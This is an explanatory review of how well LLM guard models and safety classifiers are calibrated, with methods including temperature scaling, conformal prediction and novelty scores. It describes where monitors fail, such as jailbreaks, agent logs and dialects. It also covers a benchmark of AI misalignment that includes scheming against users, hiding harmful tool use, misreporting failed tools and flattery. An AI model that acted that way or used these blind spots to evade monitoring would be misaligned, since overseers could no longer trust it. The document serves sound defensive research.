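*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models' average expected calibration error ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first version of Meta's Llama Guard) for prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% for chatbots' answers. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

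The three versions of Llama Guard were mostly too confident that text was safe, not that it was harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set and flagged only 4.4% of the harmless ones.

Jailbreak attacks, which disguise harmful requests to get past safety training, made calibration much worse for some guard models. WildGuard's ECE was 6.3% on plain requests from HarmBench and 34.9% on a set with attacks. But its F1 score on the attacks, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 92.8%, so at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most about 13 of the 35 points. The rest must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence. A weakened signal on unfamiliar prompts could have this effect.

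Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the answers. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% for answers from Solar. Llama Guard was trained on answers from Llama models, so unfamiliarity may explain the gap. However, its F1 score for Llama 2 was the lowest of the ten chatbots. Llama 2 may instead have refused most of the requests, and a guard model that leans towards "safe" classifies refusals correctly. Each chatbot also contributed only 33 to 69 answers, so these estimates are imprecise.

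Newer guard models aren't consistently better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guard models in *Safety Reconstructed*, including their own LLaDA-Guard. One of their seven datasets, PHTest, contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

| Guard model | Average ECE | ECE on PHTest | PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 15.1% | 12.1% |
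| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 30.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 65.4% | 72.1% |

Most of these models overrated the risk of harmless prompts that look dangerous. This is better evidence that they learned to associate certain words with danger than that unfamiliarity raised their scores, since words like "kill" are common in safety data.

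LLaDA-Guard works differently from the others. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and uses the difference as its raw score:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

In principle, an unusual spelling cancels out if it makes a text equally improbable under both labels. Lek and colleagues didn't test the model on dialects, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

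Unfamiliar formats caused the largest errors. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an ECE of 2% to 9% on eight ordinary tests of prompts and answers. Its ECE was 40% to 49% on logs of AI agents' actions and on tasks with a policy supplied at run time. Its F1 score on the agent logs was 10%, which suggests that it missed most of the harmful logs.

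These figures also depend on how researchers convert verdicts into labels. For the same small Qwen3Guard model on the same OpenAI dataset, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5% and Lek and colleagues 28.8%. Lek and colleagues used the model's strict mode, which treats "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, and this may explain much of the difference.

### One correction for every text

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to recalibrate guard models without retraining them. If $z$ is a text's raw score, so that its risk score is $\sigma(z)$, all three replace it with

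$$z' = \frac{z-b}{T}$$

and differ only in how they choose $b$ and $T$.

**Temperature scaling** sets $b$ to 0 and picks the positive number $T$, called the temperature, that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled texts. A temperature above 1 pulls all risk scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. But dividing the raw scores by a positive number doesn't change their order or signs, so the risk scores keep their order and each stays on the same side of 0.5.

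The NSFW-T filter scored the bedroom prompt from the first section at 0.07 in SAE and 0.69 in AAE. With a temperature of 2, the scores would be 0.22 and 0.60, and with a temperature of 5, 0.37 and 0.54. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would still block only the AAE version. Temperature scaling can change verdicts at other thresholds, but only in the same way as moving the threshold for every text.

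In Hu's results, fitting one temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change the false positive rates or the rates of missed harm. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), vary the temperature by input. In a harm classifier, that could change the order of the scores, but it couldn't move any score across 0.5.

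**Contextual calibration** sets $T$ to 1 and $b$ to the raw score of an input with no content, such as a single space. In effect, it measures the guard model's default prediction for a blank prompt and subtracts it. Liu and colleagues' figures for a space imply these default risk scores:

- WildGuard: 0.5%
- Llama Guard 2: 1.1%
- Llama Guard 3: 9.5%
- Llama Guard: 24.5%
- Aegis-Guard-Permissive: 46.9%
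- Aegis-Guard-Defensive: 70.6%.

Only the last model would flag a blank prompt. If the same defaults applied to unfamiliar text, reversion would make most of these models underrate its risk. However, a blank prompt is a poor substitute for text in an unfamiliar dialect. A familiar word can also affect the score much more than a lack of content does. The one-word prompt "unsafe" raised Llama Guard's risk score from 24.5% to 81.8%.

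The correction can be large when the default is extreme. Contextual calibration would raise a WildGuard score of 0.01 to about 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on a test with only harmful prompts, which made it look almost perfectly calibrated. But its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about two thirds of the prompts are harmless.

**Batch calibration** also sets $T$ to 1, but bases $b$ on the model's average prediction for a batch of unlabelled texts. A text with an average prediction then gets a risk score of 0.5, which makes sense only if about half the batch is harmful. On the test with only harmful prompts, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

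The table shows the average ECE for prompts.

| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
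| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

The improvements were small. Contextual calibration made every model except WildGuard better at rating prompts, but made seven of the nine models worse at rating answers. Temperature scaling made eight of the nine better at rating answers, usually by a few points.

Even a large improvement in ECE wouldn't have solved the problem with unfamiliar text, because all three methods use the same $b$ and $T$ for every text in a batch. If an unfamiliar harmless text and a familiar harmful one have the same raw score, they will still have the same score after recalibration.

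### Corrections fitted on familiar text

Liu and colleagues chose their temperatures using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording. When they instead used 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts was 19.9% rather than 26.0%. The temperature works better when the labelled examples resemble the texts in use, but a developer may have no labelled examples that resemble unfamiliar text.

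Image classifiers have the same limitation. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images barely changed the ECE on cloudy images (40.0% before, 40.3% after). *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested classifiers on X-rays from a different source and found that temperature scaling raised their confidence in wrong answers in all four settings. The classifiers had been underconfident on the familiar X-rays, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and made every prediction more extreme.

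Pham and colleagues had more success by changing the training. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and agent logs, then penalised the guard model when its confidence exceeded its average accuracy across versions of the same case. The penalty lowered expected calibration error on the three unfamiliar formats from 25–38% to 6–10%, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 12–22%.

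However, the penalty changed F1 scores by no more than about two points, so better calibration on unfamiliar text didn't make the guard model much better at telling harmful from harmless text. A different part of the training improved classification by giving versions of the same case similar internal representations. Without it, the average F1 score was 20.5 points lower.

### Separate thresholds for each group

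A developer can also give each group its own threshold. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for AAE than for SAE at all but the most extreme thresholds. No useful shared threshold would therefore have made the two rates equal, but setting a higher threshold for AAE could have done so.

Whether recalibration works depends on discrimination, or how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The two filters in the earlier example both flagged 10% of harmless requests and 80% of harmful ones in familiar wording. Unfamiliar wording shifted Filter A's criterion but reduced Filter B's discrimination. The table shows what happens if we raise each filter's threshold for unfamiliar wording, assuming scores follow bell curves of equal width.

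| Filter and threshold for unfamiliar wording | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A, shared threshold | 25% | 92% |
| Filter A, separate threshold | 10% | 79% |
| Filter B, shared threshold | 25% | 62% |
| Filter B, separate threshold | 10% | 38% |

The separate threshold almost completely fixes Filter A. Filter B can match its usual false positive rate only by missing 62% of harmful requests. To catch 80% of harmful requests, it would have to flag about 45% of harmless ones. By the same calculation, a separate threshold could restore NSFW-T's usual performance on AAE, but on Chicano English the filter would catch only about 44% of harmful prompts.

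A related option is to recalibrate each group separately. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes a strict version, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each of several groups, even if the groups overlap. But accurate probabilities don't guarantee useful flags. In the example with 400 dialect texts, recalibration would lower the scores of 0.05 to 0.02 and the scores of 0.6 to 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would no longer flag any harmless dialect texts, but it would miss all 44 harmful ones instead of four.

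Moving a threshold can also increase false positives. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared two ways of treating Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict. Counting it as unsafe raised recall from 47% to 84%, but the paper's figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 7% to 46%. Some of the texts counted as false positives may actually be unsafe, because they were labelled harmless based on Perspective's toxicity scores.

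### Labels and group membership

A separate threshold requires labelled examples from the group. If the group's false positive rate is 10%, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 harmless texts. Existing datasets often have far fewer. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) used a strict criterion for identifying African American English (AAE) and found only 74 AAE texts in its test data from the Davidson dataset. All five of its classifiers had a false positive rate of zero on these texts, probably because almost none of them were labelled harmless.

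The labels also have to be right, or the threshold will preserve the annotators' errors.

A group can also be too broad to recalibrate as a whole. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of the gap disappeared when the sentences compared differed only in the group mentioned. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Raising the threshold for every statement about Black people would let more real hate speech through to fix an error that mostly involves a few words.

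The system must also identify which groups a text belongs to while it is running. This is easy if the groups depend on what the text mentions, like the eight in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which include comments that mention women, Muslims or Black people. Dialect is harder to identify, because a short chatbot prompt may contain too few dialect features for a reliable estimate. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) relied on Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model, which was trained on 60 million tweets, but the classifier that Deas and colleagues used was often wrong even about whole documents. People could also imitate a dialect to get a more lenient threshold.

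Batch calibration for each dialect would not need labels, because it would give all dialects the same average prediction. But it would assume that harmful text is equally common in every dialect, and it would still need a way to recognise the dialect.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't try to make scores match frequencies. It gives each text a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. The standard procedure, which *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses for a robot controller, starts with a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. For a harm classifier, this could be 1 minus the probability it gives to the label. One calculates the score of the correct label for $n$ labelled calibration texts and finds the cutoff $\hat q$, which is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th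 smallest. The set for a new text is then

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}, \qquad P\big(y_{\text{true}} \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration texts and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. A text with a risk score of 0.07 gets only the label "harmless", and one with 0.97 gets only "harmful". A text with 0.69 gets both labels, and the developer could send it to a person for review.

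The guarantee requires the new text and the calibration texts to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new text's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate classifier, but a poor one gives more texts both labels.

The guarantee holds only on average over all texts. If 5% of texts are in a dialect, the sets could include the right label for 40% of those and 93% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be about 90%.

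If the new texts come from a different source than the calibration texts, even the average can fail. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier trained to sort plain prompts into a safe category and 13 kinds of risk fell from 79% accuracy to 59% on adversarial rewrites. A cutoff based on plain prompts would therefore probably be too strict about which labels to include. A change of source can also make predictions more cautious than necessary. *Green SARC* (2026), which predicts the costs of running AI agents, used short conversations to calibrate bounds that should hold 90% of the time. On long conversations, they held 98.8% of the time.

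Adaptive conformal inference corrects such errors by adjusting the cutoff as it learns whether earlier predictions were right, and it brought *Green SARC* back to 90.0%. But it needs the correct label after every prediction, which a safety filter's operator rarely has. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also found that the method restored the average guarantee after a severe change in business data, but made the prediction sets much less informative. A safety filter with this problem would give many more texts both labels.

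### Conformal prediction for groups and shifts

A developer can get a guarantee for each group by calibrating a separate threshold on that group's texts. For AAE, calibrating on only harmless texts guarantees a limit on the false positive rate. The guarantee holds with as few as nine texts when $\alpha$ is 0.1, although the actual rate then varies a lot from one calibration set to another. The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmful texts the filter misses. It also requires new AAE texts to be exchangeable with the calibration texts, so a threshold based on tweets may fail for chatbot prompts in the same dialect.

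Other versions don't require knowing each text's group. The method in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) estimates the group with a classifier, and its average guarantee holds if that classifier is multicalibrated. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a method that covers several calibrated sources and any mixture of them. This method could handle a sudden increase in AAE if AAE is one of the sources, but its guarantee doesn't cover a dialect that is missing from all of them.

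If the developer has unlabelled examples of the new texts, a shift-weighted version gives more weight to the calibration texts that resemble them. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

or how much more likely a text is in the new data than in the calibration data. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate it. The guarantee requires accurate weights, and the same text must have the same chance of being harmful in both sets. The calibration data must also contain at least some texts like the new ones.

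Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this with four safety classifiers, estimating the weights from their internal representations. For three of them, the calibration texts were perfectly distinguishable from the new data, so every calibration text got the minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions made the two groups of texts overlap more. Leong measured the benefit for only one kind of shift, where the share of prediction sets containing the right label rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma.

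Leong's new texts were mostly harmful and the calibration texts were harmless, so the two sets differed in more than wording. Harmless texts in an unfamiliar dialect might overlap more with the calibration data. If they don't, no weighting can help, because the calibration data contains no similar texts to weight more heavily.

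## What does a separate measure of novelty add?

A harm classifier may give a text a risk score of 0.5 because half of the similar texts in its training data were harmful, or because its training data contained nothing similar. Recalibration can't separate these cases, since it uses only the risk score. A separate novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data a text is, could in principle separate them. In the most direct test so far, adding a novelty score to a guard model helped it catch a few more unfamiliar kinds of harm, but one version also flagged nearly all harmless text in an unfamiliar language. Novelty seems more useful for choosing which texts people should review than for choosing which to block.

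### Mixed evidence and missing evidence

Researchers call uncertainty from mixed evidence "aleatoric" and uncertainty from missing evidence "epistemic". More training examples can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a case of mixed evidence. Annotators of HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, often disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators had highlighted many of the same words as their reasons. They apparently noticed the same things but disagreed about what counts as hateful. None of three ways of training a classifier on these labels made it accurate on such posts, although one made it suitably uncertain about them.

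When a recipe is in a dialect that the training data lacks, the classifier lacks evidence. Anyone who speaks the dialect can tell that the recipe is harmless, and a few labelled examples might be enough for the classifier to label it correctly. But asking another person about a borderline HateXplain post would mostly add another opinion.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

A common way to look for missing evidence is to train several classifiers, called an ensemble, on the same data and compare their scores. The classifiers should agree where the data determine the answer, but may generalise differently elsewhere.

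Suppose two classifiers both give one text a score of 0.5, but give another text scores of 0.05 and 0.95. The average is 0.5 for both texts, but the classifiers disagree only about the second. To measure this, one can use entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a score of 0.5:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If $K$ classifiers give scores $p_1,\dots,p_K$ with average $\bar p$, then

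$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{mixed evidence}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is whatever the classifiers' own uncertainty leaves unexplained.

| Scores | Total | Mixed evidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

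The labels under the formula are an interpretation and can be wrong. If half of the training data is harmful and both classifiers revert to that base rate on a very unfamiliar text, they will both give it 0.5. The formula then counts all the uncertainty as mixed evidence, although the classifiers had no relevant evidence. The classifiers may also both give a text 0.05 because they share a mistake, as reward models can.

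Most operators run only one classifier, so they can't measure disagreement between classifiers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula then counts all uncertainty as noise in the task, even when the model lacks knowledge. The paper also cites evidence that a model's internal representations contain some of the information needed to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Small classifiers trained on those representations can distinguish questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer.

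### Do such methods work in practice?

Methods that try to separate uncertainty due to mixed evidence from uncertainty due to missing evidence have mostly failed so far. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 12 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, which makes some correlation inevitable, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

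Mucsányi and colleagues had more success combining Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty, two measures with a correlation of only 0.15. Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting corrupted photographs but had almost no correlation with disagreement among human annotators, which the classifier's uncertainty did track. But they had tuned the distance on the same corruptions they tested it on, and its advantage vanished when they made the corruptions more severe.

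De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that correlation is a poor test of whether estimates of mixed and missing evidence are separate, because the two often occur together. They changed one at a time, removing training examples to create missing evidence and shuffling labels to create mixed evidence. In an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, disagreement among the models rose when examples were scarce and hardly responded to shuffled labels, as a measure of missing evidence should. But the estimate of mixed evidence also responded strongly to the number of examples.

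The results were much worse when de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same pretrained network. The copies rarely disagreed, and both changes strongly affected both estimates. Ensembles of fine-tuned harm classifiers may have the same problem, though this experiment used only images.

Language models can also be uncertain because a question has several good answers. A model asked to name a desert animal may spread its probability over camels, lizards and scorpions without lacking any knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five language models. On questions with a single answer, the best measure scored 0.64 at picking out wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. No measure scored above 0.43 when the test also included ambiguous questions and questions with several answers.

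For a safety filter, a measure's name therefore matters less than whether the measure helps with a particular decision. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty research on language models, gives the same advice.

### A benchmark of unseen failures

Commercial guard models are hard to test on new kinds of harm because their developers may have trained them on nearly every kind that researchers know about. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026) by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

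Feng and colleagues built a training set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure that the training set was meant to exclude. As a control, they machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

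They tried two novelty scores. One was perplexity, from a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation and the safe training conversations in the guard model's internal representation. They added each novelty score to the guard model's risk score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

They picked the largest weight $\lambda$ that didn't reduce the share of familiar failures caught and set every threshold so that the system flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations flagged by a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B.

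| Conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to disguised harmful requests | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Hiding harmful use of a tool | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Scheming against the user | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
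| Steering the user into harmful behaviour | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| Familiar failures | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 |

The published averages include the familiar failures as an eighth group, so they are higher than the averages for unseen failures. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* gives a slightly higher figure for Mahalanobis distance, 46.7%, because it lists 17.4% instead of 2.7% for missing and failed tools.

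Both novelty scores helped only a little. Just lowering the guard model's threshold until it flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations raised its published average to 44.1%, almost as high as with Mahalanobis distance. Neither novelty score helped much with tool use or insecure code. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few words in a tool-use failure are unusual, so they hardly change the perplexity of a whole conversation.

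Steering the user into harmful behaviour was the easiest failure to catch, and it may not have been entirely new. A language model checked a sample of training conversations and judged that 7.8% matched this failure's description, more than for any other failure. Feng and colleagues attribute most such matches to errors by that model.

Part of the gain from Mahalanobis distance may not be due to novelty either. Feng and colleagues measured the distance from safe conversations only, so a familiar harmful conversation could also be far from them. When they used the representation of the original Gemma model, which had no safety training, the published average was 39.4%, hardly better than the guard model alone. The distance therefore seems to depend on what the guard model had learned about harm.

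Feng and colleagues also report that a small model with novelty scores did as well as a guard model about 20 times larger. Their published averages match this claim for Qwen 2.5, with 36.7% for the small model and 36.0% for the large one, but not for Gemma 2, where the smallest model with both novelty scores reached 34.8% and the largest guard model alone reached 40.4%.

### Why the ensemble didn't help

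Feng and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their five scores. The ensemble's published average was 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model's. The five models' scores were highly correlated, so the highest rarely differed much from the others. This fits de Jong and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned copies of a pretrained network rarely disagree.

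The highest score is also an imperfect measure of disagreement, because it is 0.95 whether one model gives 0.95 and the rest give 0.05 or all five give 0.95. Using it raises the scores of some safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise to keep their false positive rate at 1%. An ensemble with more varied training data or different pretrained models might do better, but Feng and colleagues didn't test one.

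### What harmless Swahili can't show

On its own, the guard model flagged none of the harmless Swahili, compared with 1% of the familiar safe conversations. So it didn't treat an unfamiliar language as dangerous. It may have fallen back on a low default estimate of harm, since only about 27% of the familiar test conversations were harmful and the training set probably had a similar mix.

Nearly all the Swahili false positives came from adding Mahalanobis distance. The method for choosing $\lambda$ used only familiar conversations, so it did not prevent them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance reduced the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the published average stayed at 44.8%.

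That is an impressive result for 20 examples, but the benchmark includes no harmful Swahili. The 20 examples may have taught the system that harmless conversations can be in Swahili, or that anything in Swahili is safe. We can't tell which from the unchanged average, because it doesn't measure how well the system catches harm in Swahili. We also can't tell from the guard model's 0.0% whether the model understands Swahili or ignores it.

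Swahili is also only one kind of unfamiliar text. It differs from English in almost every word, so any novelty score should detect it easily. African American English shares most of its words with the training data and might get a much lower novelty score. Legal documents, game statistics and poems could each have a different false positive rate, and 20 Swahili examples would probably do little to lower those rates.

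### Two scores and two actions

When novelty is added to the risk score, a high value of one can offset a low value of the other. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. A harmless Swahili conversation with a raw risk score of −3 and a distance of 95 gets a combined score of 6.5, as does a harmful English conversation with a raw risk score of 1 and a distance of 55. Both exceed the threshold, so the system would treat them the same way, even though the Swahili conversation is merely unfamiliar.

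An operator could instead keep the scores separate, block texts with a high risk score, and send the remaining unfamiliar ones to a reviewer. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a similar idea to photographs of faces, with one action for ambiguous expressions and another for unfamiliar images. Its two scores partly overlap, since both correlate with disagreement among annotators (0.66 for ambiguity and 0.59 for unfamiliarity).

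The best action depends on what each mistake costs. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, assigns a cost of 1 to blocking a harmless comment, 5 to missing a harmful one and 0.5 to a review. If a text has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected costs are

$$\text{allow: } 5p, \qquad \text{block: } 1-p, \qquad \text{review: } 0.5$$

if the reviewer always makes the right decision. Allowing is cheapest when $p$ is below 10%, blocking when it is above 50%, and review in between.

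Sending reviewers the most uncertain texts is therefore a poor strategy. A calibrated classifier is most uncertain at 50%, where the expected loss from blocking a text is no higher than the loss from reviewing it. Yadav tested this strategy on 142,658 online comments, using the share of people who considered a comment toxic as its probability of harm. Sending reviewers the comments with calibrated scores closest to 50% was slightly worse than choosing comments at random. Choosing the comments with the highest expected loss from an automatic decision was better.

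This calculation needs a reliable $p$, and a high novelty score can be a sign that the risk score doesn't provide one. A familiar text with a calibrated risk score of 0.02 should be allowed, because the expected cost is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a review. But if 20% of the unfamiliar texts with that score are harmful, the expected cost is 1.0 for allowing one, 0.8 for blocking it and 0.5 for reviewing it, so review is the best choice. If only 2% are harmful, reviewing each one has an expected cost 0.4 higher than allowing it.

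The table applies the results from MOOD to a hypothetical filter that receives 1,000 harmless Swahili conversations and 100 unseen failures, spread evenly over the seven kinds. It assumes that the filter blocks every conversation the guard model itself flags, and that the two-score systems send only the additional flags to reviewers.

| System | Total cost if a missed harm costs 5 | Total cost if a missed harm costs 50 |
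|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 343 | 3,433 |
| Mahalanobis distance added to risk score, all flags blocked | 1,293 | 4,077 |
| Two scores with Mahalanobis distance | 805 | 3,588 |
| Two scores with perplexity | 376 | 3,244 |
| Two scores with Mahalanobis distance, after 20 Swahili examples | 361 | 3,144 |

Reviewing unfamiliar conversations leads to a much smaller total loss than blocking them. If a missed harm counts as a loss of only 5, ignoring novelty leads to an even smaller total. If it counts as 50, the novelty scores are worth using, and the best option is to review 20 Swahili conversations and use them to update the system. These figures are illustrative, because Feng and colleagues tested combined scores, and separate thresholds might flag different conversations.

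Some unfamiliar texts also have high risk scores. The bedroom prompt in African American English scored 0.69 on the NSFW-T filter, so a rule that blocks everything above 0.5 would still block it. The operator could require a higher risk score before blocking unfamiliar text automatically, but this would help only if the dialect received a high novelty score. It probably wouldn't for the toxicity classifiers trained on the Davidson dataset, because African American English was common in that data.

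Review also burdens users. If a dialect always counts as unfamiliar, its speakers may have to wait longer for answers and have more of their messages read by strangers. Training on the reviewers' decisions should reduce this burden over time.

### Where the missing information can come from

A novelty score measures how much a new text differs from the training texts, not whether it is harmful. A recipe and instructions for making poison may be equally unlike the training data if both are in the same unfamiliar language. In MOOD, the system with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili but only 1.8% of the insecure code. An operator who has no labelled examples of an unfamiliar kind of text needs another source of information about harm.

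Labelled examples of other failures help only sometimes. Feng and colleagues added six of their seven failures to the training data and tested the guard model on the seventh. The share it caught rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% for hidden tool use, but only from 0.0% to 1.9% for insecure code.

Another source is a written policy, which some newer guard models read along with each text to decide whether the text breaks any of its rules. This lets an operator define a new kind of harm without collecting examples. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reason in writing before giving a verdict. When OpenAI gave the larger one several policies at once, it got all of them right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands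 of good labels can still do better. Its tests of the models in 14 languages covered general knowledge questions, not applying a policy.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tested policy-reading models in ten African languages. It started with questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question, and other language models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules. The researchers then translated everything by machine. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

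| Model | All in English | Only the conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general model) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (fixed categories) | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |

A written policy clearly helps, but it doesn't make up for a model's poor understanding of the language. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 score of 52.0% is especially low, because flagging every conversation would score about 67% if half of them broke the rules. Translation errors may explain some of the decline. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic score to remove the worst translations, but native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages. F1 scores also don't show whether the models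 wrongly flagged harmless conversations or missed harmful ones.

A model that reads a policy may not rely on it, either. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a rule and deleted that rule, so that the remaining policy allowed the texts. DynaGuard changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3 4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. Changing the order of the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. DynaGuard seems to depend heavily on what it learned about harm in training, which may be least reliable on unfamiliar text.

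Training on more policies isn't enough to fix this. *UniGuard* reports that adding written policies to a guard model's training data raised the model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with similar policies, but only slightly improved its scores on two other benchmarks with unfamiliar formats.

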